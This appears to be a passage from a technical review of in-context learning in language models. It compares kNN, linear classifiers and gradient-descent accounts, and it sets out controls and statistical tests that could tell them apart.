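Narnoli and Surdeanu advise that kNN can safely replace the language model at a much lower cost when relevant demonstrations are available. Their AG News results support this, as kNN is only one point less accurate than GPT-4o-mini with ten demonstrations. On News Category, however, the human annotator judged 66% of the demonstrations relevant, and kNN still made 18 errors per 100 queries, compared with 13 for GPT-4o-mini.

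Relevance is also hard to use as a test. Human annotation is slow, and the language model's own relevance ratings don't show where kNN does well. GPT-4o-mini rated 98% of the demonstrations relevant on AG News and 97% on SST-2, yet kNN scored one point below it on AG News and 20 points below it on SST-2. It would be simpler and more reliable to measure kNN's accuracy on a held-out set of labelled texts, which anyone who can run kNN already has. But kNN needs many labelled texts to work well. AG News has 120,000 training texts to search, whereas someone with only a dozen labelled examples is unlikely to find ten that closely match each query.

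Mishra and colleagues tested the same idea more recently. They scored each method by weighted F1, which balances false alarms against missed cases for each label. The table gives test scores for the two datasets on which retrieved demonstrations helped most. The prompts contained the written definitions, and kNN predicted labels by a vote over the same demonstrations.

| Dataset and model | No demonstrations | With demonstrations | kNN | Share of the gain that kNN recovers |
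|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifestos, Mistral-7B | 0.404 | 0.551 | 0.515 | 75% |
| Manifestos, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.485 | 0.570 | 0.515 | 35% |
| Violence in Pakistan, Mistral-7B | 0.548 | 0.774 | 0.760 | 93% |
| Violence in Pakistan, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.704 | 0.806 | 0.760 | 55% |

The paper's headline figure, that kNN recovers 74–93% of the gain, applies to Mistral-7B. The shares are much lower for the larger Llama model. Llama also did better on the manifestos without the definitions, scoring 0.610, nearly 0.10 above kNN. Replacing the language model with kNN therefore lowers performance more when the model is stronger. All three models in Narnoli and Surdeanu's study date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may understate what a current model would add.

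A mixed system could use kNN when the retrieved labels are unanimous and call the language model for the rest, which on AG News would avoid about half the calls. On the manifesto development set, when all eight retrieved labels agreed, kNN was right 93.8% of the time, compared with 83.1% for Mistral and 89.2% for Llama. In the quarter of cases where the two leading labels were closest in support, kNN fell to 28.9%, while Mistral and Llama scored 47.6% and 49.2%. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern on tables with most of their models. SST-2 would need a separate check, because a unanimous vote there may be wrong.

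## What a kNN comparison must control to tell the accounts apart

A kNN comparison can distinguish the accounts only if its classifiers give different answers and only the learning method explains which one the language model agrees with. Narnoli and Surdeanu's study met neither condition, because it retrieved new demonstrations for each query, used all of them in the kNN vote, and gave kNN and logistic regression different features.

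### The prompt

The experiment should use one fixed set of demonstrations, say 20, for several hundred queries. The prompts then differ only in their last line, so differences between the model's answers must come from the queries. A model that only counts labels would give every query the same answer, which is easy to spot. If demonstrations were instead retrieved for each query, the most common label would change from query to query, and counting labels would look like kNN. Any one set may be unusual, so researchers should repeat the experiment with several others.

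The number of neighbours $k$ must be well below the number of demonstrations. With 20 demonstrations, for example, a kNN vote over all of them gives every query the same label, but with $k=3$ or $k=5$ the vote depends on where the query lies.

The labels should be balanced, because an excess of one label biases every method towards it, which makes the methods agree more often even if they work differently. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *kNN Prompting*, found that their kNN classifier predicted the common class too often, since a class with more examples is more likely to have one close to the query. Imbalance also hurt ordinary ICL, which averaged 68.2% on five two-label tasks with balanced training examples and 62.4% when only one in eight was positive.

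### The classifiers

Every classifier should receive the same features, so that only the algorithms differ.

The kernel vote's labels depend on its width, so the width needs tuning. One can choose the width whose labels best match the language model's on half of the queries, then measure agreement on the other half. The linear models' step sizes and penalties should be tuned the same way, with a similar number of settings, because the best of many settings will match the language model better than the best of a few.

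The comparison needs at least three gradient-descent (GD) baselines. The first is one-step GD, which often gives the same labels as a similarity vote. Without it, a match with kNN can look like evidence against GD. The second is a linear classifier trained to convergence, which tests for a fit in which the demonstrations affect one another. The third is a small non-linear network, which covers GD on a model more flexible than a linear one. Its answers depend on its random starting weights, so it needs several runs.

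A fourth candidate would be kernel GD with the same Gaussian kernel as the vote, run until it fits the demonstrations. It initially gives the same labels as the vote, so any later difference comes only from the residuals.

### Prior knowledge

A zero-shot run (one without demonstrations) measures the model's prior knowledge, which varies widely in strength between datasets. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, gave models as many demonstrations as would fit in the prompt, with either the usual labels or flipped ones. Flipping the labels lowered LLaMa-2-70B's accuracy by 51 points on AG News but by only 2 on SST-2. A classifier that treats labels as arbitrary names would lose no accuracy on either dataset.

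Kossen and colleagues also built a task that could not have appeared in any model's training data. They took private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked the model who had written each one. LLaMa-2 models did better than guessing, and swapping the two names hardly changed their accuracy. Unseen data like this suits a kNN comparison better than any public benchmark.

A zero-shot prompt doesn't show the model the format of the task or the permitted labels, so zero-shot accuracy may understate what the model already knows. Shuffled labels provide a second baseline. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) compares true labels, shuffled labels and arbitrary new tokens. If shuffling makes no difference, the model is ignoring the content of the demonstrations. With arbitrary tokens, a model can beat chance only by learning the labels from the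 prompt. The paper also records how often the answer repeats the label of the last demonstration. With two balanced labels in random order, a rate well above 50% would point to a bias towards recent labels.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) distinguishes shuffling all the labels from swapping them consistently. After shuffling, the correct answer is still the original one, so the test measures how much a model relies on the demonstrations' labels. After a consistent swap, the model has to learn the new relationship between inputs and labels. Two small models, Mamba2 and Zamba2, gained little from correct labels over random ones, yet both could learn swapped labels. So a model that tolerates random labels may still be able to learn from correct ones.

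### Why 91% against 89% says little

Even with these controls, overall agreement can mislead. Suppose an experiment has 1,000 queries and two labels, and that the model and both classifiers give each label half the time:

| | Queries | Model gives kNN's label | Model gives logistic regression's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers agree | 900 | 850 | 850 |
| Classifiers disagree | 100 | 60 | 40 |
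| All | 1,000 | 910 | 890 |

The model agrees with kNN on 91% of queries and with logistic regression on 89%. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is $(0.91-0.5)/0.5=0.82$ for kNN and 0.78 for logistic regression. These figures alone don't establish that the model behaves much like both classifiers and a little more like kNN.

But the same 850 queries appear in both totals, and another 50, on which the model's label differs from the one both classifiers give, count against both. Only the 60–40 split on the disputed queries can favour one classifier over the other. If the model were equally likely to match either classifier on these queries, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time (two-sided $p\approx0.06$). The 95% confidence interval for kNN's share runs from roughly 50% to 70%.

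The number of disputed queries therefore matters far more than the total number of queries. With 200 disputed queries, the same proportions would give a $p$ of about 0.006. A sample of 50 queries with the same rate of disagreement would contain five disputed ones, and even if the model matched kNN on all five, $p$ would be 0.06.

After fitting the classifiers to the fixed demonstrations, researchers can search a large pool of texts for disputed queries, on which the classifiers disagree, or construct them, like the three in the earlier worked example. The texts don't need true labels because the test only compares predictions.

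True labels can still help rule out the explanation that the model agrees with kNN more often only because kNN is right more often. With two labels, exactly one classifier is right on each disputed query. If kNN is right on 60 of the 100, a model that answered every query correctly would produce the 60–40 split without resembling kNN, because it would agree with kNN on those 60 queries and on none of the other 40. A model that really behaves more like kNN might instead agree with it on 36 of the 60 and 24 of the 40, which is 60% of each group.

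### The ceiling set by reordering

Language models' sensitivity to the order of the demonstrations limits how well kNN or logistic regression, which ignore order, can match them.

Suppose that, for every query, the model gives its usual label in 95% of orders. A classifier that ignores order can then agree with the model on at most 95% of queries on average, so kNN's 91% would be four points below the maximum, not the nine points suggested by comparing it with 100%. Two random orders would agree on $0.95^2+0.05^2=90.5\%$ of queries, which is below that maximum because order can change the model's label in both runs.

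The instability could also be concentrated in a few queries. If predictions were stable on 90% of queries and coin flips on the rest, the ceiling would again be 95%, but two orders would now agree on 95% of queries. Estimating the ceiling therefore takes more than two orders per query. Concentrated instability would also weaken the comparison more, because if the unstable queries were the 100 disputed ones, the 60–40 split would be noise.

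Averaging the model's log-odds over, say, ten demonstration orders for each query reduces this noise. Each order should be paired with its reverse, so that every demonstration has the same average position in the prompt, because some of the effect of order is systematic. Kossen and colleagues switched between usual and flipped labels partway through the prompt, in both directions. After equal numbers of both kinds of demonstration, the model's predictions still depended on which kind came first, and later demonstrations had more influence.

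### Classifiers built on the model's own outputs

General-purpose text embeddings may not capture what a language model treats as similar, so the model's own representations are a natural choice of features. Two studies have built accurate classifiers from such representations, but their results are easy to misinterpret.

Xu and colleagues divided the labelled examples into a few demonstrations and a larger set of anchors. Their method has three steps:

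1. Put each anchor in the prompt as if it were the query, and store the model's probabilities for every token in its vocabulary together with the anchor's true label.
2. Do the same for the real query, which gives a distribution $p$.
3. Find the three anchors whose stored distributions $p_i$ are closest to $p$, and take a vote of their labels.

The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{p_i(v)}$, which is zero when the two distributions are identical.

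Xu and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL on six datasets with eight labelled examples per class. Their method averaged 77.1%, against 63.3% for ordinary ICL. When they kept only the probabilities of the label words, the average was 72.9%, so the rest of the vocabulary also carried useful information. The advantage over ICL was smaller in larger models. Across ten datasets with 128 examples per class, it was 17 points for a model with 0.8 billion weights and 5 points for one with 30 billion.

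The method works because it can correct the model's consistent errors. In one case, GPT-2 XL labelled a text about a novelist "book" when the right answer was "artist". It made the same mistake on some anchors about other novelists, but the vote uses the anchors' true labels, so the method returned "artist".

This is evidence that the model's outputs for similar texts resemble one another, but not that the model takes a vote, because the vote happens outside the model and uses labels that the model never receives. If anything, the higher accuracy is evidence against a close match, since two methods whose accuracies differ by 14 points must give different labels on at least 14% of queries.

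*Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* (2024) works one stage earlier, with the hidden state from which the model computes its output probabilities. Its method, Hidden Calibration, averages the hidden states of the labelled examples in each class, generally 16 per class, and gives a query the label of the nearest average, or centroid. These are the macro F1 scores on TREC, a dataset with six types of question, with four demonstrations in the prompt. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the six classes.

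| Model | Ordinary ICL | 3-NN on outputs | Centroids of outputs | Centroids of hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 13.0 | 27.5 | 23.5 | 55.9 |
| OPT-2.7B | 15.9 | 33.8 | 33.8 | 61.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.1 | 49.3 | 49.2 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.8 | 43.2 | 46.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 23.2 | 54.8 | 56.8 | 75.6 |
| Llama 2 34B | 21.1 | 53.7 | 53.0 | 68.4 |

ICL was at a disadvantage here because four demonstrations can't show all six labels, so comparing the other columns is more useful. Switching from 3-NN to centroids on the same outputs changed the score by at most 4.1 points. Keeping the centroid method but using hidden states instead of outputs raised it by 15 to 32 points. Researchers who give their classifiers different features could easily mistake an effect of this size for a difference between algorithms.

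Features that work better for one classifier may not work better for another. Xu and colleagues found that kNN did slightly worse on GPT-2 XL's hidden states than on its outputs, averaging 75.4% against 77.0%. They also used a different distance measure for each, so a fair comparison has to hold the distance measure fixed as well as the features.

The centroid method might seem to favour the gradient-descent account because it is closely related to one-step GD. With $N$ balanced examples, hidden states $h_i$ and labels $y_i$ of +1 and −1, the difference between the two centroids is

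$$c_+-c_-=\frac{2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_ih_i ,$$

which points in the same direction as the weight vector after one step of GD from zero. The nearest-centroid rule compares $h\cdot(c_+-c_-)$ with a constant. But the researchers calculated the centroids themselves, so its success doesn't show that the model takes a GD step, just as the success of kNN Prompting doesn't show that the model votes.

Without any demonstrations, GPT2-XL's average score over ten datasets rose from 23.3 with ordinary zero-shot prompting to 49.2 with centroids of hidden states. Adding demonstrations to the prompt didn't improve on 49.2. The classes were already well separated when the model had no demonstrations to learn from. In OPT-2.7B, more demonstrations did make the classes more distinct, but either account could explain that.

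The last hidden state is also a poor choice for comparing algorithms, because it already contains the model's answer. The log-odds between two label tokens are a linear function of that state, so some linear classifier always reproduces the model's choice between them exactly, however the model arrived at it. A fairer test would take features from earlier layers and put each text in its own prompt without any labels, so that the features can't reflect the labels.

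### Changing one label at a time

Agreement between a transformer and a kNN baseline is a correlation, but an intervention can test what causes the transformer's answer. A simple one is to relabel a single demonstration and leave everything else unchanged. The nearest-neighbour account predicts a large effect on the answer if that demonstration is the one nearest to the query, and a small effect if it is far away.

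A linear fit can predict the opposite. Suppose three demonstrations have a single feature with values 1, 2 and 3, and the query has the value 1. The table shows how much the prediction rises when one label changes from −1 to +1, for a linear model without a constant term:

| Relabelled demonstration | Distance to query | 1-NN | Kernel vote, width 1 | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.15 | 0.14 |
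| 2 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.43 |

Under least squares, the farthest demonstration has three times as much influence as the demonstration identical to the query. One-step gradient descent gives the same proportions here, so distinguishing it from a converged fit requires inputs with more than one feature.

Relabelling a demonstration also changes the balance of labels, so the comparison should be between relabelling a near demonstration and relabelling a far one that had the same label and occupied the same position in the prompt. It should measure the model's log-odds, because changing a single label may shift them without changing the answer. When Kossen and colleagues randomised a growing share of the labels on SST-2, the log-likelihood that LLaMa-2-70B gave to the correct labels fell as soon as 20% were random, but accuracy stayed fairly steady until the share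 reached 60%.

In the closest published experiment, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022, *Z-ICL*) added an exact copy of the query to the demonstrations, with either the right or the wrong label. The task was to classify product reviews as positive or negative. GPT-J's accuracy was 90.8% when the copy had the right label. It fell to 26.1% when the copy had the wrong label, which GPT-J repeated 73.9% of the time. For the larger GPT-NeoX, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 18.3%.

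One demonstration can evidently have a very large effect. But Lyu and colleagues scored each label by how probable it made the query's text, the reverse of the usual method. A copy of that text earlier in the prompt makes it easier to predict, particularly after the same label, so literal repetition could explain much of the result. They also found that random labels did far more harm when the demonstrations were the query's nearest neighbours than when they were chosen at random. This fits a similarity vote, but one step of gradient descent also tends to give more weight to similar demonstrations.

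Kossen and colleagues put one or four copies of the query among ten demonstrations from SST-2. The models always gave the copies' label when there were four, but not when there was only one. Kossen and colleagues concluded that ICL "does not implement a nearest neighbor predictor". The result excludes 1-NN, but 3-NN would produce the same pattern, because two other neighbours can outvote one copy but not four. A kernel vote of moderate width would also produce it. The failure with one copy counts equally against a converged linear classifier that fits all its demonstrations, since it would also label the copy correctly.

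*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) tested the extreme case by replacing every demonstration's input with the query and giving each copy a random label. Performance was significantly worse than with most other kinds of demonstration. All the classifiers in this comparison would also do badly, because with identical inputs they could use only the label counts. The result therefore can't favour one account over another.

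Some measures of ICL build in the nearest-neighbour account. *Contrast Matters* (2026) usefully separates blind copying of a label from copying that depends on similarity. But it scores ICL by comparing the model's prediction with the labels in the prompt, weighted by their similarity to the query. That is a kernel vote, so a model that performed least squares perfectly could score low.

None of these experiments relabelled each demonstration in turn and compared the effects with the weights that fitted classifiers give the demonstrations. This test would distinguish a kernel vote from a converged linear fit much more directly than measuring agreement does, but it couldn't distinguish a kernel vote from one step of kernel GD. It also wouldn't show where in the network the comparison takes place. Finding that out requires changing activations, as Gao and Gao did with the key vectors at label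 tokens.
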